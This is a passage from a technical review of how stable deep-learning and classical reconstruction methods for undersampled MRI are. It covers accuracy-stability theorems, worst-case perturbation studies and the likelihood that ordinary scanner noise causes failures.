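The researchers also ran sparse regularisation with wavelets on the undisturbed measurements of both signals, and it showed no tumour in either case. Replacing one set of measurements with the other therefore made little difference to its output, so it was stable against this disturbance. This is partly because the software accepted any signal that matched the data to within a tolerance of at least 0.01, which is more than the tumour's whole contribution to the measurements. Signals with and without the tumour could both meet this tolerance, and the method returned whichever had the smaller wavelet coefficients overall.

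Although the classical method is stable, it gives a false negative for the patient with the tumour even when there is no noise. The network can get both patients right if the noise is well below 0.0056, but it becomes unreliable as the noise approaches that level. Which method is better depends on how noisy the scanner is.

The preprint also proves a general version of this comparison for signals measured with on-off patterns, as in some optical devices. Gottschling and colleagues construct sets of signals that include one lying mostly in the kernel. For any number p above 2, every map with a worst error of at most 1/p on such a set is at least p times more accurate than sparse regularisation, but its local Lipschitz constant is at least p. Sparse regularisation's constant stays below a limit that hardly grows with the length of the signal. This limit is about 131 for a signal of 65,536 points,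 so at that length the theorem proves that the more accurate map is also less stable only when p is above about 131.

### Why training invites the problem

The theorem assumes that the error is small on x and x′, and standard training is meant to make it small on every training image. The theorem also assumes that x and x′ have nearly equal measurements. A larger training set has many more chances to contain such a pair, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images. There are 499,500 pairs in a set of 1,000 images and about 50 million in a set of 10,000.

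More training data therefore does not remove the danger. It usually makes the network more accurate, but it also adds pairs of images and does not move the measurements of existing pairs further apart. Gottschling and colleagues argue that training on many sampling patterns at once does not remove the danger either, because each patient's scan uses only one pattern, and the kernel of that pattern determines which images the data can distinguish. Deep MRI was trained this way and was still unstable.

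Adding just two images to the training set can be enough to cause instability. Another theorem concerns undersampled Fourier data and a training set on which both sparse regularisation and a trained network are perfect. For any γ between 0 and 1, the researchers can choose two new images, each within a distance γ of an image already in the set, so that every network that minimises the training loss on the enlarged set has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 1/γ. This holds provided that the type of network is flexible enough to fit the data.

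With γ = 0.01 the Lipschitz constant is at least 100, but the two images that produce this ratio differ by only 0.01, and the proof guarantees a change of only 0.005 in the output. A large Lipschitz constant can therefore come from a change that is steep but too small to see. The damage is visible only if the two outputs are also far apart.

### Good on one image, bad on its neighbour

The later version of the theorem does not require the map to recover x′ well. Let x″ be an image within η of whatever the map returns for x′. Gottschling and colleagues show that the local Lipschitz constant is then at least

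(‖x − x″‖ − 2η) / η

Suppose a map recovers the two-pixel image (1, 0) correctly but returns (1, 3) for the image (1, 1). The measurements are 0.01 apart and the outputs are 3 apart, so with η = 0.01 the bound is 298. The researchers note that this can happen when x is in the training set and x′ is close to the set but not in it.

The extended version explains less than the original, because a map that turns two nearby measurements into very different images is unstable by definition, whether the images are right or wrong. The original is more surprising because it starts from two good reconstructions. The extended version is still useful for diagnosis. If a network does well on one scan and badly on another with almost the same measurements, its users have found an instability without searching for a perturbation.

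Scan measurements from a different hospital usually differ a great deal from the training data, so a network may perform poorly on them because of distribution shift alone. Such results are therefore not evidence of instability.

### Why data consistency is not enough

Gottschling and colleagues conclude that data consistency, AΨ(y) = y, does not rule out the assumptions of their theorem, although it looks like a natural safeguard. A map Ψ that recovers x and x′ perfectly already meets this requirement for both, because applying A to the correct image gives the correct data.

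For an ill-conditioned operator, strict consistency can force a map to be unstable. In the two-pixel example, the only image that exactly reproduces the measurements (y₁, y₂) is (y₁, 100·y₂), so the only consistent map is the exact inverse, which multiplies errors in y₂ by 100. When the operator has a large kernel, consistency does not constrain the part of the image in that kernel, as the damage to Deep MRI's data-consistent images showed.

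A looser approach is to collect a set of plausible images and return the one that best fits the data. This fails in the same way if the set contains both x and x′, because a disturbance as small as the difference between their measurements can change which of them fits better. To prevent this, the set must leave out at least one image of every such pair.

### How compressed sensing excludes dangerous pairs

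Compressed sensing achieves this with a joint condition on the images and the forward operator. The version that Gottschling and colleagues use is the robust null space property of order s. It requires constants ρ, between 0 and 1, and γ > 0 such that

‖v_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)·‖v_R‖₁ + γ·‖Av‖₂

for every vector v and every set S of at most s positions. Here v_S contains the entries of v at the positions in S, and v_R contains the rest. The subscript 2 marks the usual Euclidean norm, and the subscript 1 marks the sum of absolute values. If the images are sparse in wavelets, v is a list of wavelet coefficients, and A includes the step that turns them back into an image.

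The condition prevents a vector from being both concentrated in a few entries and nearly invisible to the instrument. If v has at most s non-zero entries, one can choose S to contain all of them. The term with v_R then vanishes, leaving

‖v‖₂ ≤ γ·‖Av‖₂

If two images each have at most s/2 non-zero coefficients, their difference has at most s, so ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ·‖Ax − Ax′‖. When their measurements are within η of each other, the images are within γη, and the lower bound in the instability theorem is at most γ − 2, which is harmless if γ is moderate.

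Restricted isometry gives the same protection. One of the researchers' proofs uses a version in which ‖Av‖² lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times ‖v‖² for every sufficiently sparse v. Two sparse images whose measurements are 0.01 apart can then differ by at most about 0.014.

The null space property gives no real protection when γ is large. The two-pixel instrument shrinks the image (0, 1), which has a single non-zero pixel, by a factor of 100, so the property holds for this instrument only with γ of at least 100. If the tumour in the 2020 experiment counts as sparse, γ must be at least 72. The classical method was stable in that experiment because it left the tumour out, and the sampling did not guarantee that the method could recover such a detail.

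Gottschling and colleagues use the error guarantee of sparse regularisation for the extended theorem. The measurements of x′ equal those of x plus a disturbance of size at most η. If x is sparse, the output for x′ is therefore within Cη of x, where C is the constant in the guarantee. The image x″ is then within (C + 1)η of x, so the lower bound is at most C − 1. With the constants of about 8.8 and 10.5 from the 2005 theorem, C − 1 is below 10.

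They stress that this protection comes from designing the measurements and the reconstruction together for a particular class of images. Sparse regularisation can also be unstable if the null space property fails.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem requires two realistic images with nearly equal measurements and a network that recovers both, so it does not show that every trained network is unstable. The 2020 preprint was subtitled "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". The published paper's subtitle is more careful and refers to hallucinations and an accuracy-stability trade-off.

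The main argument for "typically" was that the kernel in undersampled MRI is large. In 2020 Gottschling and colleagues wrote that such a kernel would "typically offer a multitude of ways" to produce a dangerous pair. By 2023 they wrote only that there "may well be many possible ways". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because most patterns in the kernel look nothing like the difference between two real anatomical images, and in neither version did they measure how often dangerous pairs occur in an ordinary training set.

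Scans of two different patients usually differ in overall shape, which the low frequencies record well. Instability is more likely to arise from a pair of images that show the same anatomy and differ only in one fine detail. Few training sets contain both images of such a pair, but the theorem applies to any two images that the network recovers, including images outside the training set. A network that is good at recovering faint, unfamiliar details is therefore more prone to instability than one that smooths them away.

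The theorem is also a poor explanation for much of the damage in the tests by Antun and colleagues. The original and disturbed images in those tests were almost the same, so they were not a dangerous pair. A map could recover both accurately by returning nearly the same picture for each. The extended theorem describes the networks' failure to do this but does not explain it.

Conversely, suppose that every pair of images in some class satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ K·‖Ax − Ax′‖ in the Euclidean norm. Then there is a map that recovers every image in the class exactly from noise-free data and has a Lipschitz constant of at most K everywhere. This follows from Kirszbraun's theorem, a standard result about extending functions without increasing their Lipschitz constant. If K is moderate, a better network could avoid the instability on that class, although the theorem gives no method for training one. If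 K is very large, retraining can make the network stable only by making it less accurate on some images, and keeping both accuracy and stability requires better measurements.

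## Are classical methods any more stable?

Classical methods looked much safer than networks in the 2020 tests. Antun and colleagues also reconstructed the perturbed data with sparse regularisation and saw no comparable damage. In the first version of their theory paper, Gottschling and colleagues reproduced some of these images and called sparse regularisation "much more stable to the given perturbations".

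However, the search tailored those perturbations to the networks. Suppose one map multiplies the first of two measurements by 100 and the second by 1, and another map does the reverse. Noise of 0.01 in the first measurement changes the first map's output by 1 and the second's by only 0.01. The second map looks a hundred times more stable, although the two are equally sensitive. A fair comparison needs a separate search for each method.

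The same bias affects part of an experiment with random noise. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 noise patterns, kept the one that produced the largest artefact in Deep MRI's image, and tested the classical method on that same pattern.

### How to attack total variation minimisation

Attacking a network is fairly easy, because the software that trains it can also compute how its output changes with its input. The output of total variation minimisation has no explicit formula to differentiate, because a computer finds it through thousands of small steps.

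Genzel and colleagues therefore unrolled the algorithm, treating each step as a layer of a network so that backpropagation could trace how a changed measurement affects the final image. Tracing thousands of steps takes too much memory and lets numerical errors build up, so they started from a nearly finished solution and traced fewer further steps, 200 for knee scans.

Genzel and colleagues trained the networks on noisy measurements. The study covered more than 25 networks and used over two years of GPU time. The networks included a post-processing U-Net and ItNet, an unrolled network that alternates a U-Net with a data-consistency step eight times. In most of the tests, the researchers also tuned total variation minimisation to the exact noise level, an advantage it would not have in a real scan. They then attacked every method with the same limit η on the noise.

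They ran four main tests:

- **Simple signals.** Each signal had 256 values and a few jumps. The data were 100 Gaussian measurements, which are sums of all the values with random weights.
- **Handwritten digits.** Each image had 784 pixels and 300 Gaussian measurements.
- **Ellipses.** Each image had 256 by 256 pixels, and the data covered 40 radial lines of k-space, about 17 per cent of the total.
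- **Knee MRI.** The images came from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They had 320 by 320 pixels, and the simulated data covered 50 radial lines, again about 17 per cent.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the size of the true image. Each cell lists the error without noise, with random noise and with worst-case noise. The noise level is a percentage of the size of the measurements.

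| Test and noise level | Total variation | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple signals, 6% | 0.0 / 9.7 / 17.2 | 2.5 / 7.7 / 18.3 | 0.5 / 5.3 / 16.4 |
| Digits, 10% | 15.3 / 34.2 / 50.9 | 9.8 / 12.4 / 25.1 | 2.5 / 7.3 / 18.1 |
| Ellipses, 8% | 0.4 / 5.5 / 20.7 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 20.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 / 19.0 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | 8.4 / 8.7 / 13.0 | 8.2 / 8.3 / 9.8 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 9.2 |

At these noise levels, ItNet had a lower worst-case error than total variation minimisation in every test. The U-Net did about as well as total variation minimisation on signals and ellipses, and clearly better on digits and knees. The order can change when there is less noise. With 0.5 per cent worst-case noise on the ellipses, total variation minimisation had an error of 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for ItNet and 4.3 per cent for the U-Net.

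The tests differ in how well they suit the classical method. The simple signals match its assumptions perfectly, and it recovers them exactly when there is no noise. The digits suit it badly because Genzel and colleagues treated each image as one long row of pixels, so the method compared only neighbours within that row. The knee scans are the most realistic case, and the networks did better than the classical method on them at every noise level.

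These errors include both a method's error without noise and the error that noise adds. On the knee scans, worst-case noise added 4.6 percentage points to the error of total variation minimisation, 2.1 to ItNet's and 1.7 to the U-Net's. The networks' advantage therefore does not come only from their lower error without noise.

Worst-case noise also harmed all three methods far more than random noise of the same size. On the ellipses, it raised the error of total variation minimisation from 5.5 to 20.7 per cent. A large gap between ordinary and worst-case noise is therefore not unique to networks.

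### Similar errors can look very different

The damage to the classical reconstructions was mostly easy to see. In the ellipse images, total variation minimisation lost resolution, turned smooth shading into steps and produced isolated dots. In the knee images, it blurred fine details until the image resembled an oil painting.

The networks' images stayed sharp, but strong worst-case noise produced false ellipses in the ellipse images and tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee. The central part of the knee, which matters most for diagnosis, changed little. Genzel and colleagues stress that the false vessels appeared only at noise levels that already severely distorted the classical reconstruction.

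A radiologist can see that a blurred image is poor but may mistake a false vessel for real anatomy. Two methods with the same numerical error can therefore differ in how likely they are to mislead. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their error measure is insensitive to several kinds of visual distortion.

### The transfer test

The false ellipses could have come from the network or from the disturbed data. To find out which, Genzel and colleagues used total variation minimisation to reconstruct an image from data with an 8 per cent disturbance that they had made for ItNet. The same false ellipses appeared. In a similar CT test with 60 projection angles, the false ellipses were already visible in the crude image, before the U-Net processed it.

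Genzel and colleagues concluded that the search had added ellipse-like features to the measurements and that the network had reproduced them. On this reading, the network was responding correctly to misleading data. A method that ignored such features might also miss a real, faint ellipse.

In the reverse test, by contrast, disturbances made for total variation minimisation did not do similar damage to the networks, so the classical method has weaknesses of its own. The published examples come from too few images to establish how often disturbances transfer between methods, but they show that the 2020 pattern, in which the networks failed and the classical method did not, is not universal.

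Genzel and colleagues also tested the original fastMRI sampling pattern, which records parallel lines in k-space and keeps about 23 per cent of the data. This is more than the 50 radial lines provide, but both total variation minimisation and a trained network became more vulnerable and produced line-shaped artefacts. The pattern leaves gaps in one direction of k-space, so some vertical features of the image lie closer to the kernel, and a small disturbance in the measurements can visibly change them.

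A stable reconstruction also does not protect software that later interprets the image. Genzel and colleagues trained a network to identify the digit in each reconstructed image, then found disturbances that changed its output for both classical and learned reconstructions. In their example, a person could still recognise every reconstruction as a 9.

### Four methods, each attacked separately

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel made another two-sided comparison in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. They used real multi-coil data, whereas Genzel and colleagues had simulated the simpler single-coil case. They selected ten knee images at random from fastMRI and reconstructed them at fourfold acceleration with four methods:

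- a U-Net;
- E2E-VarNet, the unrolled network that Buğday and colleagues later attacked;
- sparse regularisation with wavelets;
- ConvDecoder, an untrained network.

ConvDecoder starts with random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of a single scan. It uses no training images and relies instead on an architecture that fits natural-looking images more readily than noise.

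The researchers searched for a separate disturbance for each image and method, then tested each disturbance on all four methods. For the two untrained methods, they developed a search that does not require unrolling.

All four methods were vulnerable. Disturbances designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on sparse regularisation, as in the 2020 tests. But disturbances designed for sparse regularisation damaged it significantly and had only a mild effect on the U-Net, so this experiment alone would have made the U-Net look like the stable method.

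ConvDecoder is sensitive to worst-case disturbances even though it is not trained on past images, so such training cannot be the only cause of the instability.

ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and sparse regularisation, and E2E-VarNet appeared slightly less robust. Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods on these results, because their search may have come closer to the worst case for some methods than for others.

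### Parallel imaging without neural networks

Some widely used MRI methods involve neither training nor sparsity. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested two of these, the parallel-imaging methods CG-SENSE and GRAPPA, in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*. CG-SENSE uses maps of each coil's sensitivity to find the image that best fits the data from all the coils. GRAPPA fills each gap in k-space with a weighted sum of nearby samples. They also tested a multi-coil version of sparse regularisation.

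Zhang and colleagues used 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration and computed a disturbance for CG-SENSE in a single step. It changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by at most 1/255 of the maximum brightness, about one grey level in an ordinary digital picture. The change was invisible in the zero-filled image, but the CG-SENSE reconstruction visibly failed. The same disturbance also ruined the GRAPPA and sparse reconstructions, although the researchers had not tailored it to either method.

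They also attacked an unrolled network and examined which of its parts amplified the disturbance. Passing the disturbance through one of the trained blocks changed little, but passing it through one data-consistency block severely degraded the image. The data-consistency block, which has no trained layers, solves a system of linear equations to bring the image closer to the measurements, much as CG-SENSE does. At least in this example, the main weakness was in the part that the network shares with classical methods.

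The evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues published only a few example images and no error statistics. They also bounded the disturbance in the zero-filled image, where it can look invisible even though it is much larger in the measurements. Suppose the forward operator A shrinks some pattern by a factor of 10. The zero-filled image is AᴴAx, so it contains the pattern at one hundredth of its true strength, and CG-SENSE has to multiply it by 100 to recover it fully. A change of 0.01 in the zero-filled image then becomes a change of 1 in the reconstruction. But the measurements must change by 0.1, ten times as much, to cause that change in the zero-filled image, because Aᴴ shrinks the pattern by another factor of 10.

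### Ill-conditioning as a shared cause

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to ill-conditioning. A scan that samples a quarter of k-space with 15 coils produces almost four times as many measurements as the image has pixels. But the coils partly record the same information, so some patterns in the image barely affect any of the measurements.

The problem gets worse with acceleration. *Multi-coil MRI by analytic continuation* (2022) calculates the singular values for a brain scan with 200 by 200 pixels and up to eight coils. At twofold acceleration, two coils on opposite sides of the head are enough to make the kernel trivial, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is fairly low. The ratio is higher at threefold and fourfold acceleration, and at fourfold more patterns are so weak in the data that they are practically in the kernel. Random sampling can make recovery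 harder in such a small scan, because the missing lines may cluster and leave wide gaps.

In the later version of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues suggest that ill-conditioning may have contributed to the instabilities that Darestani and colleagues found in classical methods, because highly accelerated parallel MRI is itself moderately ill-conditioned. This is reasonable, but it applies to networks as well. MRI-VN, one of the networks that Antun and colleagues attacked, reconstructed 15-coil scans from only 15 per cent of the data, so part of its instability may also have come from ill-conditioning.

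Gottschling and colleagues also reply that the reliability of sparse regularisation may depend on how it is implemented, since some studies have found it robust to worst-case noise. For example, a method that allows a larger mismatch with the data responds less to small disturbances but can also lose faint details. Stability therefore varies among classical methods, as it does among deep learning methods.

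They also soften their general position by saying that classical methods may share some of these problems, although "arguably" less dramatically than certain networks, and that they do not mean to favour either approach.

### What the proved bounds cover

Classical methods do have one advantage that standard networks lack: mathematicians can prove limits on how far some of them move. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, analyse a family of methods that minimise

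½‖Af − y‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|ᵖ

Here f is the image or a list of its coefficients. The power p determines which kinds of image the method tends to produce. Tikhonov regularisation uses p = 2, and sparse regularisation uses p = 1.

For p = 2, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

σ / (σ² + 2λ)

over the singular values σ of A. Simple algebra shows that this is never more than 1/√(8λ). With λ = 0.005, a disturbance can therefore grow at most fivefold, whatever the instrument. Raising λ lowers the limit but also makes the image less accurate, so del Aguila Pla and colleagues argue that a comparison should first tune each method for accuracy.

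For p between 1 and 2, they prove that the output moves by at most

(2r)²⁻ᵖ · K / (λp(p − 1))

times the change in the measurements. K measures how strongly A can amplify an image, and r is a limit on the size of the reconstruction over the range of measurements that the user considers. The bound is local, because r depends on that range. It also contains the factor 1/(p − 1), which is 10 for p = 1.1 and 100 for p = 1.01, and which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

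For p above 2, the guarantee is weaker. The change in the output is at most a constant times the change in the measurements raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With p = 3, the bound is proportional to the square root of the change in the measurements, so making that change 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

The formula gives no bound for p = 1, the case at the centre of the dispute, and the method may not even have a unique answer. In the earlier example of an instrument that records only the sum of two pixels, the candidates (10, 0), (5, 5) and (2, 8) all have the same sum of absolute values, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. Restricted isometry restores a unique, stable answer for sparse images, but del Aguila Pla and colleagues point out that its stability constant is difficult or impossible to calculate for a real instrument. Many practical methods also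 do not meet the theory's conditions.

Their results for other values of p do not directly cover total variation minimisation of two-dimensional images either. The theorems apply to a penalty on f itself or on an invertible transform of the image. A two-dimensional image has about twice as many brightness differences as pixels, so the transform from pixels to differences does not qualify.

### Why a robust method can still fail an attack

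Total variation minimisation can be provably robust and still be attacked successfully, though Buğday and colleagues see a contradiction between the studies that report these two findings. The compressed-sensing guarantee limits the error to a constant times the noise, and the constant can be well above 1, so the guarantee allows errors much larger than the noise.

In Genzel and colleagues' tests on simple signals, for example, worst-case noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent caused errors of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.6 per cent in total variation minimisation. These errors were a little over three times the noise, so they grew roughly in proportion to it, as a guarantee of this form permits. The method is robust in the mathematical sense, but 6 per cent noise still caused an error of 17 per cent.

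The guarantee also limits only the total error, not where it appears. In a 256 by 256 image, an error of total size 1 changes each pixel by about 0.004 if it is spread evenly, but changes a single pixel by 1 if it is concentrated there.

*Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (2022) shows that a disturbance can exploit this freedom. The paper's mathematical model adds the measurements of one narrow spike to those of a one-dimensional signal. The spike adds only two jumps, so total variation minimisation can recover the signal and the spike exactly. The method works as intended, but the reconstruction contains a bright point that was not in the original signal. The artefacts in the paper's experiments were more varied than this single point. Genzel and colleagues saw similar isolated dots in their ellipse images.

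### Why no search has settled the ranking

A search for worst-case noise can miss the worst case because the error has many separate peaks (the problem is non-convex) and each run of the search climbs only one of them. Genzel and colleagues ran the search from fewer than ten random starting points for each large image, which has tens of thousands of unknowns.

Every search gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. If a search finds an error of 13 per cent for one method and 10 per cent for another, the true worst cases could be 13 and 20 per cent. More computing can raise these lower limits but cannot prove that either is the maximum.

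The searches also differ in quality. For the simple signals, Genzel and colleagues used 300 search steps against each network but 30 against total variation minimisation. For the ellipses, they used 1,000 and 250, and for the knees they used equal numbers. A longer search could only have increased the error they found for the classical method, so this does not undermine their finding that the networks did at least as well. But a step against one method is not equivalent to a step against another, and the true worst case for a network may be harder to find.

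Genzel and colleagues give two reasons to trust their search. The gap between random and worst-case noise was consistent across their tests, and the search detected a severe instability in a network they had trained without noise. These results make a gross failure of the search less likely, but it could still have missed a weakness in a particular network.

In some cases, a proof could settle whether a classical method is more stable than a network. For Tikhonov regularisation, the singular values give the exact Lipschitz constant. If a search finds a disturbance that changes a network's output by a larger factor than this constant, the network is less stable by that measure. Proving that the network is more stable would require an upper bound on its own Lipschitz constant, which a failed search does not provide.

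In their 2024 review, Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case disturbances than sparsity-based methods. Heckel also co-wrote the 2021 comparison, so the two assessments are not fully independent. In 2026, Buğday and colleagues still saw no consensus, although they thought the literature leaned towards classical methods being more stable. Their own experiments attacked only networks, so they do not test this view.

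The two-sided experiments support the more cautious position of the 2024 review. They show that classical methods are also vulnerable, and in the tests by Genzel and colleagues, well-trained networks were at least as robust as total variation minimisation at the higher noise levels. They do not show that the networks that failed in 2020 are stable, and they cover few scan types and no diffusion models. For now, a hospital choosing between two methods would have to attack both on its own type of scan, with the same limit on the noise in the measurements, and compare the size and appearance of the resulting errors.

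## Do damaging disturbances occur in ordinary scans?

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani and colleagues describe an MRI scanner as a closed system without an adversary. They also list ordinary causes that disturb the measurements, such as a failing coil, a drifting magnetic field or a patient who moves. When researchers attack a reconstruction network by searching for the worst disturbance, they can prove that a harmful one exists, but they don't learn how often chance or a physical fault produces one.

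### Why the probability is not zero

Suppose a disturbance e visibly damages the output of a continuous reconstruction map. Because the map is continuous, slightly different disturbances do almost the same damage, so every disturbance in a ball of some radius δ around e is also harmful. Gaussian noise and other common noise models give every such ball a positive probability, because their probability density is never zero.

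Gottschling and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.6 of their 2023 text, for maps that meet the conditions of their accuracy-stability theorem. Theorem 4.6 covers both a large change in the output and the appearance of a false detail. The same minimum probability applies to every image in a small ball around x, so the failure is not limited to one exact image.

### Why it can still be negligible

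A positive probability can be far too small to matter. Theorem 4.7 gives a more explicit bound for undersampled Fourier data. Let e = Ax′ − Ax, and suppose that every disturbance within δ of e produces an image far from x. If E is the random noise, then

P(failure) ≥ P(‖E − e‖ ≤ δ)

The theorem requires e to be larger than δ, so the ball does not include the case of no disturbance at all.

For Gaussian noise with a mean of zero, the right-hand side is at most

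(δ/‖e‖)²ᵐ

where m is the number of measurements. This limit holds however strong the noise is. It follows from applying Markov's inequality to exp(−s‖E − e‖²) and choosing s so that 1 + sσ² = (‖e‖/δ)², where σ² is the noise variance per measurement.

In the fourfold scan described earlier, m is 16,384. Even if the ball is so large that δ is 90 per cent of ‖e‖, random noise lands in it with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁹. The noise is spread over 16,384 directions, so typically about 1/128 of its total size lies along any one of them. Noise strong enough to extend as far as the ball in the ball's direction is therefore almost always carried outside it by its components in other directions.

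The theorem gives only a lower bound, however, and the harmful disturbances may fill a region much larger than one ball. Suppose a map fails whenever the first measurement is wrong by more than 0.01. Gaussian noise with a typical size of 0.01 per measurement then makes it fail in 37 per cent of scans, even though any small ball inside the harmful region has a negligible probability. The theorems therefore do not establish whether a network will fail by chance often or never.

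### Noise with a chosen mean

In the second part of Theorem 4.6, Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for any probability below 1, they can choose Gaussian noise with a small mean, of size at most η, that causes failure with at least that probability. The proof sets the mean equal to the harmful disturbance e and makes the random part so weak that the noise almost never leaves the ball around e. The noise is therefore the harmful disturbance with a little random variation.

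The researchers acknowledge that this theorem doesn't specify the size of the variance. Theorem 4.7 goes further because it only requires the mean to lie within δ of e. The probability of failure approaches 1 as the number of measurements grows, provided that the noise in each measurement becomes weak enough.

Thermal noise in a scanner averages to zero, so a non-zero mean represents a systematic error that recurs in every scan, for example from poor calibration. The theorems show that a small systematic error can make failure almost certain if it resembles a harmful pattern, but they do not show that the errors of real scanners resemble such patterns.

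Zero-mean Gaussian noise is also an incomplete model of scanner noise. Noordman, Yakar and colleagues (2023) note in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* that one common type of data-consistency layer assumes normally distributed noise in k-space. Real noise is more complex because it accumulates from various sources around the scanner.

### What random noise did to two networks

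In the experiment mentioned earlier, Gottschling and colleagues tested Deep MRI with zero-mean Gaussian noise on a heart scan that kept 33 per cent of the data. They drew 100 noise patterns and selected the one that caused the largest artefact. With that noise, the network removed a real feature from the image, and the result still looked realistic.

Picking the worst of 100 draws is a search, although a much weaker one than gradient ascent. If a failure this bad occurs in 1 per cent of draws, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 draws is 63 per cent. If it occurs in 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. One published example is therefore compatible with very different failure rates.

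The experiment makes an extremely small probability implausible for this network and image, because an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁹ would not turn up in 100 draws. Even a rate of 1 per cent could matter in a hospital, because an MRI examination contains many slices. If each of 30 slices had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, about 26 per cent of examinations would contain at least one bad slice.

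The AUTOMAP experiment used noise with a non-zero mean, which the researchers made by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to each of three worst-case disturbances computed for one image. They then applied the results to the measurements of a different image. All three produced noticeable artefacts, but these looked so unphysical that a practitioner could easily recognise the failure.

This result shows that a harmful mean does not have to be specific to the patient, so a fixed fault in a scanner could in principle damage many people's images. To do so, the fault would have to resemble a pattern that the researchers found by optimisation, and the experiment provides no evidence that real faults do.

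Networks trained on noisy data usually handle random noise well. In the knee tests by Genzel and colleagues, 2.5 per cent random noise raised ItNet's average error by only 0.1 percentage points.

Such a small increase makes frequent, severe failures unlikely, but an average can hide rare ones. If noise added 10 percentage points to the error of one knee scan in a hundred and nothing to the rest, the average would rise by 0.1 points, the same as the observed increase. A small false detail would add much less than 10 points, so it would be even harder to detect in an average.

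### Noise as strong as a real scanner's

In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) tried to make worst-case tests more realistic. They tested a U-Net and E2E-VarNet on multi-coil knee scans from fastMRI, at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. Because of limited computing power, they trained smaller versions of both networks, such as an E2E-VarNet with 8 unrolled steps instead of 12. They expected the results to carry over to the full networks but had not yet checked.

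Earlier searches had tried to damage the whole image. Morshuis and colleagues concentrated on injuries, using boxes that experts had drawn around them in the fastMRI images. They searched for the noise z that maximised

‖S ⊙ (Ψ(y + z) − x)‖ subject to ‖zᵢ‖ ≤ η‖yᵢ‖ for each coil i

Here x is the image computed from the full data, and S is a mask that sets everything outside the boxes to zero. The limit η went up to 2.5 per cent, and each search took ten gradient steps.

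As the noise grew stronger, image quality inside the boxes fell at a similar rate for both networks. E2E-VarNet gave better images throughout, but its data-consistency steps did not make it noticeably less sensitive to the noise, which surprised Morshuis and colleagues.

A senior radiologist helped assess individual images. In one case, the fully sampled scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. With 2 per cent noise at eightfold acceleration, the sprain could look like an acute injury in the U-Net's image and an old tear in E2E-VarNet's. In another case, the ligament was ruptured, but the noise made the ligament look more uniform in E2E-VarNet's image, so a radiologist could miss the rupture.

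When the researchers aimed the noise at the whole image instead, the ligament changed much less. This may explain why Genzel and colleagues, whose search did not specifically target the central part of the knee, saw little change there.

Morshuis and colleagues found that the thermal noise in the background of the scans was about as strong as their disturbances, and argued that similar noise could plausibly occur in practice. But equal strength does not make the disturbances as likely as ordinary thermal noise, which is spread over all directions, while the search concentrates the same amount of noise where it does the most damage. The study shows how much harm noise of a realistic strength can do, but not how often that harm occurs.

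### Small rotations and other physical causes

The same study tested small rotations, which provide better evidence about everyday risk. The researchers rotated the scan data by up to 5 degrees in either direction, in steps of 0.1 degrees, to simulate a patient lying at a slightly different angle. At each step, they reconstructed the image, rotated it back and compared it with the original. They kept the angle that did the most damage.

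Rotations generally did less harm than optimised noise, as expected, because the search could vary only the angle. But a rotation of −4.9 degrees made the sprained ligament look fuzzy in the U-Net's image, which could lead a radiologist to diagnose a tear. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the image reconstructed from the full data.

Quality changed gradually with the angle, and a considerable range of angles reduced it substantially. A patient could easily end up at one of these angles by chance, because only one number has to match, rather than a pattern in thousands of measurements at once, as with optimised noise. If the harmful angles covered 1 degree of a 10-degree range, and every angle in that range were equally likely, one scan in ten would be affected.

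The test is still a simplification, because the simulated patient lies at one angle for the whole scan. If a patient moves during the scan, the measurements from before and after the movement belong to different positions, so no single still image fits them all under the usual forward operator. A failed coil also makes the assumed operator wrong.

Motion and coil failure can change the measurements a great deal, and a poor image after a large change is not evidence of instability. Darestani and colleagues give both faults as reasons to study worst-case disturbances, but did not test whether either produces a disturbance like the ones their search found.

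### New settings and new noise levels

If a hospital changes its scanner settings, every later scan may differ from the training data. This distribution shift does not require an unlucky noise pattern.

The 2020 tests and later runs on MoDL showed that changing the number of samples alone can worsen a network's images, even when the scan records more data. *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) lists this as a potential source of instability, but it is better described as distribution shift because the input changes substantially.

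Performance can also suffer when the signal is weaker relative to the noise than it was in training. Morshuis and colleagues cite a large analysis that found this in entries to the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a competition between MRI reconstruction methods. According to Gottschling and colleagues, entries in that challenge produced overly smooth images at higher noise levels. Excessive smoothing can hide real details, but it does not mean the network is unstable.

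Noordman and colleagues report that unfamiliar anatomy and changes to the sampling pattern also affect networks. They suggest that data consistency may make networks less sensitive to such changes. However, it has less influence at higher acceleration, because the scanner records less data for the image to match.

### New scanners and new body parts

Darestani and colleagues compared how much image quality trained and untrained methods lose under distribution shift. They tested several variants of each of the four methods from their worst-case tests, again at fourfold acceleration. Sparse regularisation and ConvDecoder do not learn from past images, but researchers still tune their settings, such as λ for sparse regularisation, on a particular dataset.

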